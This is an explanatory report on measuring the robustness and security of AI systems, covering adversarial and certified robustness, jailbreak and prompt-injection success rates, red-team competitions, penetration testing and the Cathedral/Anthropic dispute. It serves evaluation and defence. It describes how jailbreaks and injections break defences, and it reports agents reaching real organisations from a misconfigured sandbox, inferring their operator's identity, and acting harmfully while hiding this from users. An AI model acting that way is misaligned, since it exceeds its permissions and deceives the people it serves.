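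One team that introduced Epic's warning system combined the two approaches in a randomized trial on real patients. The team's own account, AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, describes how about 600 patients received standard care with or without the automated alerts. After five months, the team concluded that it would be unethical not to use the system. The trial tested whether the alerts improved care, which depends on how staff respond as well as on how often the model is wrong, so a favourable result does not rule out a high rate of false alarms.

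## Tests under deliberate attack

The methods described so far estimate how often a system fails on cases that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses the cases. A fraudster, for example, can keep resubmitting the one claim that the detector misses. Researchers first learned to measure this weakness in image classifiers, where it is fairly easy to define what the attacker may do.

### Robust accuracy

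An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would see the same thing as before. To measure resistance to such changes, a tester first sets a limit ε on their size. Under the L∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single colour value. Under the L2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. Robust accuracy is the share of test images *x*, with correct labels *y*, for which the classifier *f* satisfies

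*f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every change δ of size at most ε.

One successful change is enough to make the image count as a failure.

Testers can't try every allowed change to an image. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move up or down by as much as 8 levels out of 255, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of it. Testers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the model misclassify the image. A successful attack shows that the model isn't robust on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure. A confidence interval accounts for the choice of test images but not for the weakness of the attack.

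The resulting error can be very large. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Most attacks on such models follow the gradient, and seven of the defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless, which hid the classifier's mistakes without removing them. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence while keeping to each paper's own threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and resources. They broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, reducing it to 55%. Of the two defences that didn't hide the gradient, the better one kept an accuracy of 47%. It used adversarial training, in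 which the classifier learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images.

Athalye and colleagues also list checks for whether an attack is too weak to be informative. With no limit on the size of the change, any attack should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. Raising the limit should raise the success rate. An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, and random guessing shouldn't find failures that a guided search has missed. An auditor can run these checks without knowing what is wrong with the defence.

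After 2018, researchers tried to make such tests harder to get wrong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no adjustable settings, and listed its results beside those each defence's designers had reported. The leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) adopted it as the standard test. Because designers may build defences against a fixed test alone, the leaderboard also accepts results from outside attacks and shows the worst of these in a separate column. The software prints a warning if the one attack that doesn't use gradients lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the others do, because this suggests a hidden gradient.

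Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Test set and limit | Models | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean robust accuracy | Mean accuracy lost compared with an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
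| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ limit labels 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.3% under attack, up from 47% under attack in 2018. An attacker can still change the answer on about a fifth of the images the model would otherwise get right. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% without an attack. If it gets every attacked image wrong, and all errors are equally bad, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of images come from attackers. Papers on new defences usually leave out the accuracy of an ordinary model, which is needed for this calculation.

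Critics have also questioned how much the leaderboard lets an attacker change an image. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that changes of 8/255 alter images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so the scores may exaggerate the danger to a system with such a detector. But a detector is another classifier, and an attacker who knows about it can try to fool both at once. Robust accuracy measured on the original classifier alone doesn't show how well the two would do together.

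### Certified robustness

A defender can escape the contest between attacks and defences by proving that no allowed change to an image will alter the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof. For a given classifier and threat model, robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the classifier's accuracy under an attack.

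Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a guarantee for a classifier of any design. They add random noise to every colour value of the image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and do this many times. The original classifier labels each noisy copy, and the "smoothed" classifier returns the most common label. Suppose that label has a probability of at least *p*₁ and every other label has a probability of at most *p*₂. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change with an L2 size below

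*R* = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The formula works because altering the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the move is small compared with the spread of the cloud, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the share of copies given each label can't change much. In the worst case, every copy with a different label lies in the direction of the move, and the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁), which is the formula for *R* with *p*₂ = 1 − *p*₁. With σ = 0.5, a label given to 90% of the noisy copies is safe up to a radius of 0.64, and one given to 99% is safe up to 1.16. Nobody can improve on the formula without knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with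 the same probabilities would give a different answer.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel by the full 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the images harder to recognise, so the classifier they used for a radius of 3 correctly classified only 44% of unaltered images.

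The guarantee is partly statistical because nobody can calculate *p*₁ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The number of copies limits the radius, by the same logic as the rule of three. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the tester can conclude only that the other labels have a combined probability below 0.007%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. When the vote among the copies is too close, the smoothed classifier gives no answer, and an attacker may be able to cause this.

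A more serious limit is that the proof covers only L2 changes. Changing every colour value of a typical ImageNet picture by 4 levels, as the leaderboard's ImageNet test allows, produces an L2 change of about 6, far outside the radii above. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that using other kinds of noise can't fix this. The variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of values in the image to guarantee robustness against L∞ changes for any classifier, so in large enough images the noise hides the picture.

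Some classifiers come with a guarantee that doesn't depend on sampling, because their designers limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the score for the top label leads by a margin *m*, and the lead can shrink by at most *K* for each unit of change, no change smaller than *m*/*K* can alter the answer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. It certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, 8 points more than earlier models of this type but well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached in 2019 with their weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

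Neither approach carries over easily to chatbots. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that adding a small amount of normally distributed noise to a word has no clear meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that answer questions about pictures, but its guarantee covers changes to the picture, not the question. An attacker can also change every word of a harmful request and keep its meaning, so a guarantee that covers only changes up to a certain size would leave out many of the attacks that matter.

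### Attacks on language models

Auditors of language models rely mainly on red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. They usually test for jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and for prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful.

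Evaluations of these systems repeated the mistakes of 2018. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers had mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attacks on small budgets, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them. It rose from 2% to 96% against one defence, and from as little as 1% to more than 95% against two others. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the judge.

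They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human testers. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%, so the automated search missed real failures. A case counted as a success for the humans if any participant managed it, so the result doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program.

Adaptive testing is still far from routine. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) describes such tests of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. One earlier defence, for example, had not been tested against attacks tailored to it.

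### When two success rates are comparable

A published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on a Llama 2 model gave success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the two numbers measure different things. The 31% came from one response to each prompt, while the 89% came from generating 392 responses to each prompt and submitting the most promising one to the judge. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses have a 98% chance of including at least one that is, so the method with the higher rate may not be better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two rates to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one.

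They argue that a success rate is an estimate, and that testers have to define the quantity it estimates with a three-part threat model. The success criterion specifies which responses count as failures. The distribution of goals specifies what attackers ask for and how often. The attacker's conditions cover access, knowledge, resources and other constraints. Testers also need a rule for combining attempts, such as counting a goal as achieved if any of 50 attempts succeeds.

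Each part can change the result. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, one defence let through 76% of attacks when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. If the 76% were compared with another defence's result against fully informed attackers, the difference would partly reflect what the attackers knew.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means the two quantities being estimated are worth comparing, which rules out comparing a rate based on one attempt with a rate based on 392. Measurement validity means each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate. If either requirement isn't met, larger samples won't fix the comparison.

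To see how much repetition matters, they gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models. They tried 49 settings that control how randomly the models choose words, and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each setting, or about 240,000 per model. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under all but the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses was much higher, and it rose as the settings became more random. The added randomness made success less likely for many prompts, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. A tester who looked only at the higher figure might wrongly conclude that random settings made the typical response more dangerous.

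In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 prompts from an earlier study 50 times each, with no jailbreaking method, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods in the earlier study had achieved 88% on the same model, and most had achieved less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that some of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks comes from having many tries. A study that counts the best of 50 attempts should compare its method with 50 repetitions of the plain prompt.

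A test lacks measurement validity if its prompts don't represent the goals the tester cares about. The 160 prompts were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers the harmless ones will get a worse score without being any less safe.

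Judges can also distort comparisons between models. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge with fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking. Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one look more vulnerable than the other. Suppose half of the attacks on each model succeed, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. If it detects 76% of the successes on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, it will report a success rate of 46%. If it detects 90% of the successes on the second and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, it will report 60%. Auditors can correct for this only if they measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method.

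### One attempt or a hundred

The formula for finding at least one failure in a series of checks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, also applies to *k* independent attempts on one prompt. Prompts differ in *p*, so the expected success rate across prompts is the average of this expression, which depends on how *p* is distributed.

Three systems can have the same 1% failure rate on a single attack attempt, with the failures spread differently across prompts. In the uniform system, every prompt has a 1% chance of causing a failure on each attempt. In the concentrated system, 1% of prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do. In the mixed system, many prompts almost never cause a failure and a few cause one fairly often.

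| Share of prompts with at least one failure | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| Mixed | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| Concentrated | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The probabilities in the mixed row follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses beta distributions in this way to predict the risk from many attempts. For a given single-attempt rate, the uniform system always gives the highest result. An auditor who applies the simple formula to the average rate therefore gets an upper limit, which may be far too high.

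An auditor who tries each prompt once can't distinguish the three systems, however many prompts there are. Repeated attempts on the same prompts reveal the difference, though they add little to an estimate of the average rate. A developer could fix the concentrated system by finding and blocking the few bad prompts. The uniform system has no such prompts, so limiting the number of attempts would help more.

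*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a measure that suits an attacker who needs a method to work every time. It counts a prompt as a success only if all *k* attempts succeed, so the expected rate is the average of *p*ᵏ. The concentrated system's rate stays at 1% for any number of attempts, while the uniform system's rate falls almost to zero after two or three. The uniform system is therefore the least vulnerable of the three to this attacker, although it is the most vulnerable to a patient one.

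Auditors don't have to assume a distribution if they keep a record of every attempt. If *s* of *M* recorded attempts on a prompt succeeded, the chance that a random *k* of them include a success is

1 − C(*M* − *s*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, ten attempts would include a success 27% of the time. In a random order, the first success would come after about 25 attempts on average. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that these calculations describe a real attacker only if the attempts genuinely differ. A model set to give the same answer every time will turn a hundred identical attempts into one. As a check, the paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses as a share of the number of attempts, which should be close to one.

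### A public competition

Most red-teaming figures come from small groups of specialists or from automated attacks. Gray Swan ran a larger test, a public prompt injection competition sponsored by UK AISI and several of the developers whose models were tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

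The same attempts give much higher failure rates if a scenario counts as failed whenever the model fails at least once. By this rule, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. These figures, not the 0.5% and 8.5%, are the relevant ones for a company that wants to know whether a determined group could get its agent to misbehave.

The success criterion also affected the measured rates. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official attack success rate. The stricter criterion makes sense for studying attacks that users wouldn't notice, but it excludes cases where the agent does harm, such as deleting a file, and then admits it.

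The rates also depend on which attacks people try. When Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them against all the models, success rates rose, ranging from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL. Neither set of rates predicts how often attacks will succeed in practice, because nobody knows what mixture of strong and weak attacks an agent will face.

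Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, since participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But "upper bound" is too strong, because more skilled participants or a longer competition might have found better attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Only about 3.4% of those attempts succeeded, but in tests with a subset of the attacks, the success rate for most models reached nearly 100% within ten queries per goal.

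### Does a low rate mean a strong system or a weak attacker?

A low success rate can mean that the system is strong, that the attackers weren't very good or that they gave up too soon. The near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned were accurate for the original tests, but they were poor evidence of robustness because the attackers hadn't tried hard enough. A high rate is much easier to interpret, because even a weak attacker's success shows that the system is vulnerable.

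One response is to give every attacker the same budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that shared prompts and judges don't make a comparison fair if each attack keeps its own search settings, and compares attacks that can make the same number of calls to the target model. This removes an obvious source of unfairness, but the choice of budget can still determine which system looks safer. Suppose one system has a 1% chance of failing at each attempt on any prompt, while another always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the others. Attacks succeed less often against the first system if they get up to five attempts per prompt, but more often if they get six or more. After 100 attempts, the success rates are 63% against the first and 5% against the second.

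Some researchers instead include the effort in the score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes the usual rate for treating a success on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget, and its own score gives less credit to successes that take more queries. This makes the score harder to interpret, because a system that fails quickly on half the goals can get the same score as one that fails slowly on all of them.

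*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably across one area of harm, such as biology or cyberattacks. It gives separate figures for an attacker who screens candidate jailbreaks cheaply before testing them fully and for one who doesn't. Policymakers may find a dollar figure easier to use than a percentage. But the estimate includes the developer's price per query, so a model will appear less secure if its developer halves that price, even though the model hasn't changed.

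Plotting attack success against effort avoids having to choose a single budget. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival analysis, the method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to measure how much effort an attacker needs before the first successful attack. The curve shows what share of goals an attacker has reached after each amount of effort, so readers can look up the budget that fits their situation. A benefits agency that locks an account after five rejected claims could look at the result for five attempts, provided that fraudsters can't open new accounts.

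The shape of the curve also helps show whether testing stopped too early. If new successes have become rare, more effort of the same kind may not find many more, although a new method still could. In Gray Swan's competition, total successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the testers had no sign that they were running out of ways to succeed. Some later successes, however, were probably variations on earlier ones.

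Nasr and colleagues set a stricter test, with no limit on the attacker's budget. They ask whether a defence can be broken at all, regardless of the effort required, and follow the convention in cryptography of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. A defence that fails after a day on rented hardware isn't secure by that standard. This is the right test for a developer who claims that a defence solves the problem, or for a system that a wealthy government might attack. It is less useful to a buyer choosing between two imperfect products, because both will probably fail, and the buyer needs to know how much more effort one takes to break than the other. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors which fail their test can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

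A stated threat model shows both kinds of reader what a test measures. It should specify what the attackers knew about the defence, how many attempts they had, whether they could adapt to the system's responses, what counted as success, and what was out of bounds, such as breaking into the software around the model.

None of these methods fully accounts for the attackers' skill. Two people with the same instructions and the same number of queries can get very different results, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. They still think the ranking reflects real differences between the models, because most models faced a similar number of participants, between 130 and 160. That argument supports the order of the models more than the rates, since all the participants might have missed the same weakness.

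An auditor can check the testers' skill by giving them the same budget to attack a system with known weaknesses. If they rarely break that system, their failure to break the audited one is little evidence that it is robust. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues similarly test the attack by removing the limit on how much it can change the image. An attack that fails even without this limit is too weak to show that a defence works.

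## Security testing of the whole system

A fraudster who can't fool the benefits agency's detector might still steal an examiner's password and approve the claim by hand. Security auditors therefore examine the accounts that can reach the model, the tools and outside software connected to it, the stored data, and the file of weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards.

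Security tests of a whole system usually produce a list of findings rather than a rate. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a closed test environment) on its own research platform. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Each of these three findings is a leak to fix, but nobody has a full list of possible leaks, so a rate can't be calculated from them.

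Audits of whole AI systems are less common than tests of models. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. They screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept 58 that focused on how the parts of a system work together. About two-thirds of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. In aerospace, by contrast, such audits date from the 1960s.

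According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Bloomberg reported that a small group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's employee, who had legitimate access. Tests of the model alone would have missed this weakness.

### A penetration test, step by step

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They first agree on the scope, which covers the systems they may attack and where they start. Starting with only the public website tests the defences against strangers, while starting with an employee's account tests how much damage one stolen password could do. Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI developers to cover the whole organisation, including models that only employees use, because these can cause harm too.

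*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that wider access to technical information, such as code and logs, gives better assurance but raises the risk of a leak. An auditor's account with access to the model weights is one more account that an attacker could steal.

The two sides then write the rules, such as whom to call in an emergency and how much private data the testers may open to prove they got in. When AI agents do the testing, written rules aren't enough. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes security evaluations in which the prompts told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, and the models reached real organisations.

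The contract also sets the length of the test, often one to three weeks. The testers map the system, look for weak points, exploit them just enough to prove they are real, and see how far into the system each one leads. For every finding, the report gives the location, the evidence, the likely damage and a suggested repair.

Many testers also give each finding a severity score from 0 to 10, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In version 3.1, the base score combines how easy a weakness is to exploit with how much it harms the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. A weakness that lets anyone on the internet read all the data, but not change it or shut anything down, scores 7.5 (high). If the attacker first needs an ordinary user account, the score falls to 6.5 (medium).

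The base score does not depend on what the exposed data are, so a flaw that exposes lunch menus scores the same as an otherwise identical flaw that exposes model weights, unless the testers adjust for the setting. It also rates each weakness separately, although attackers combine them. A leaked password for a minor tool and an overly broad permission might each be rated medium but together give an attacker access to the model weights. A count of findings at each severity level is a better summary than average severity, which falls whenever the testers add a trivial finding.

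After the owner makes repairs, the testers repeat their attacks and try variations, because a repair may block the reported attack without fixing its cause. Without a retest, the findings describe only the system before the repairs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes an incomplete retest in 2026. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general way around its safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version.

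### Bug bounties and attestations

In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for weaknesses and pays for each valid one, usually more for severe ones. The programme can run all year and attract people with skills that no single team has. But nobody records the hours of people who looked and found nothing, so a month with few reports could mean that the system is secure or that the rewards are too low to interest anyone.

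Bounties work better for software bugs than for jailbreaks, because a bug usually has a specific fix, while blocking one jailbreak may leave many rewordings that work. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers still need effective channels for outsiders to report jailbreaks, including those limited in scope. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak confined to cyberattacks.

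For a security attestation, an accountant or certification body checks a company's controls, the rules and mechanisms meant to keep it secure. In a SOC 2 report, a common form in the United States, an accounting firm gives its opinion on those controls. A Type 1 report covers whether they were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A certificate under the international standard ISO 27001 covers the company's system for managing security risks.

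This work can only produce a rate of compliance. Suppose the company's rule is to close an employee's account within a day of departure, and the auditor checks 30 random departures and finds no late closures. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of all closures could still have been late. Even perfect compliance wouldn't stop an intruder who uses a current employee's account.

| | Who looks | What a good result certifies |
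|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A hired team, for a fixed time | The team found no serious weakness within the scope, or confirmed that the owner had repaired those it found |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who chooses to | The company accepts reports, and has no valid ones outstanding |
| Attestation | An accountant or certification body | The company had the stated controls and, in some forms, followed them over a period |

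### Measuring effort and repair

Testers can make findings easier to compare by reporting how much effort they took. The simplest measure is the number of expert hours before the first serious finding. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives several such figures from UK AISI, where Davies leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. The Decoder reports the figure for GPT-5.5.

| Target | Time to find a jailbreak |
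|---|---|
| Models before six months of improvement | 10 minutes |
| Models after six months of improvement | 7 hours |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Safeguards against other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks | 6 hours |

Davies also reports that models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and that the institute had broken every system it tested. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. He credits the improvements to developers' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models.

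The best-known official figure comes from UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It compares two models released six months apart and reports that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort for the second model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

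That estimate may rest on only two timings, which are too few to make it precise. Suppose the institute timed one search per model, and each search's chance of success stayed constant from minute to minute. The search times for two equally secure models would then differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. Experts' search times probably vary less, and a large improvement is still the most likely explanation, but its size is very uncertain. Timing several teams on each model would narrow the range. UK AISI also cautions that a jailbroken model's answers may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

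Estimates of the expert hours needed to find a jailbreak can also become out of date quickly. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, the next jailbreak may take much less of an expert's time.

The AI Security Leaderboard, developed by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much it costs to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000.

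The number of findings per unit of effort shows whether a team is running out of weaknesses to find. If a team finds 12 weaknesses in its first week, 6 in the second and 3 in the third, and the number keeps halving, further weeks of the same work would turn up about 3 more in total.

Time to repair measures the owner's performance rather than the testers', and it is easy to miscalculate when some vulnerabilities remain unrepaired. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source software projects, and knew of repairs for 629, or 12%. Averaging the repair times of those 629 would give too short a time, because the slowest repairs haven't happened yet. Survival analysis corrects for this by treating each unrepaired vulnerability as having lasted at least until the date of the count. The 12% is also not a final repair rate,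 since some of the disclosures may have been very recent.

### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

Two teams that test the same system separately can estimate how many weaknesses both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose team A finds 20 weaknesses and team B finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. Team B found 10 of A's 20, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 15 findings are half of the total, the total is 30. In symbols,

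estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different weaknesses, so about 5 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The upper end of a standard 95% interval for the total is about 36, so 0 to 11 weaknesses could remain.

The calculation assumes independence, which means that team B is no more likely to find a weakness that team A found than one that A missed. In practice, some weaknesses are easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Suppose the system has 40 weaknesses, 16 easy and 24 hard. Each team finds 12 of the easy ones, with 9 in common. Team A finds 8 of the hard ones and team B finds 3, with 1 in common. The teams again have 20 and 15 findings with 10 shared, so the formula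 still gives 30, but 15 weaknesses remain undiscovered instead of the estimated 5.

Applying the formula separately to the easy and hard weaknesses gives the correct numbers, 16 and 24. But auditors rarely know how to sort them, and an estimate based on one shared finding is extremely imprecise. Teams that use the same software or had the same training will also overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate can be too high if the teams divide the work, with one checking accounts and the other checking cloud storage, because they will then share few findings even if they miss very little. Neither team can find weaknesses outside the scope, so the estimate doesn't cover them.

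The client can estimate team B's detection rate from the share of team A's findings that B rediscovered, even without estimating the total number of weaknesses. Here that share is 50%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 70%. B's true detection rate is probably lower, because easy weaknesses probably make up a larger share of A's list than of the system as a whole.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

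In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. The agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT, and reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

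The companies agree on much of what happened but not on what it means. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post's reporting, reports that Cathedral's draft report describes a severe mismatch between new attack methods and the defences of important American technology. Cathedral argued that flaws in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

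Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed all its activity. It confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. But it said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Cathedral answered that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

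Anthropic's spokesperson said that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the third-party tools. If so, the first serious finding took under 12 hours counted from the switch to those tools, or several days counted from the first attempts.

The severity score depends on whether it measures what the agents reached or what they might have reached next. Because Cathedral limited its access, the test can't show whether an intruder could have moved from the business systems to the weights. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's invitation. He concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem, one that most companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Cathedral, which sells security tools, and Anthropic,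 which needs its customers' trust, each have a commercial interest in their own account. Neither has named the affected software, so outsiders can't score the weaknesses themselves.

### Interpreting a clean result

If Anthropic is right about the failed attempts, a test limited to its own software would have found nothing after several days, while its salary records remained exposed. A clean result shows only that a particular team found nothing within the scope and time it had.

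A test that finds no weaknesses is more reassuring if the team has a high detection rate. A team with a 50% chance of finding each weakness, independently of the others, will miss all of them about 3% of the time if there are five, but half the time if there is only one. A clean result is therefore much better evidence against many weaknesses than against a single one, even though an attacker may need only one.

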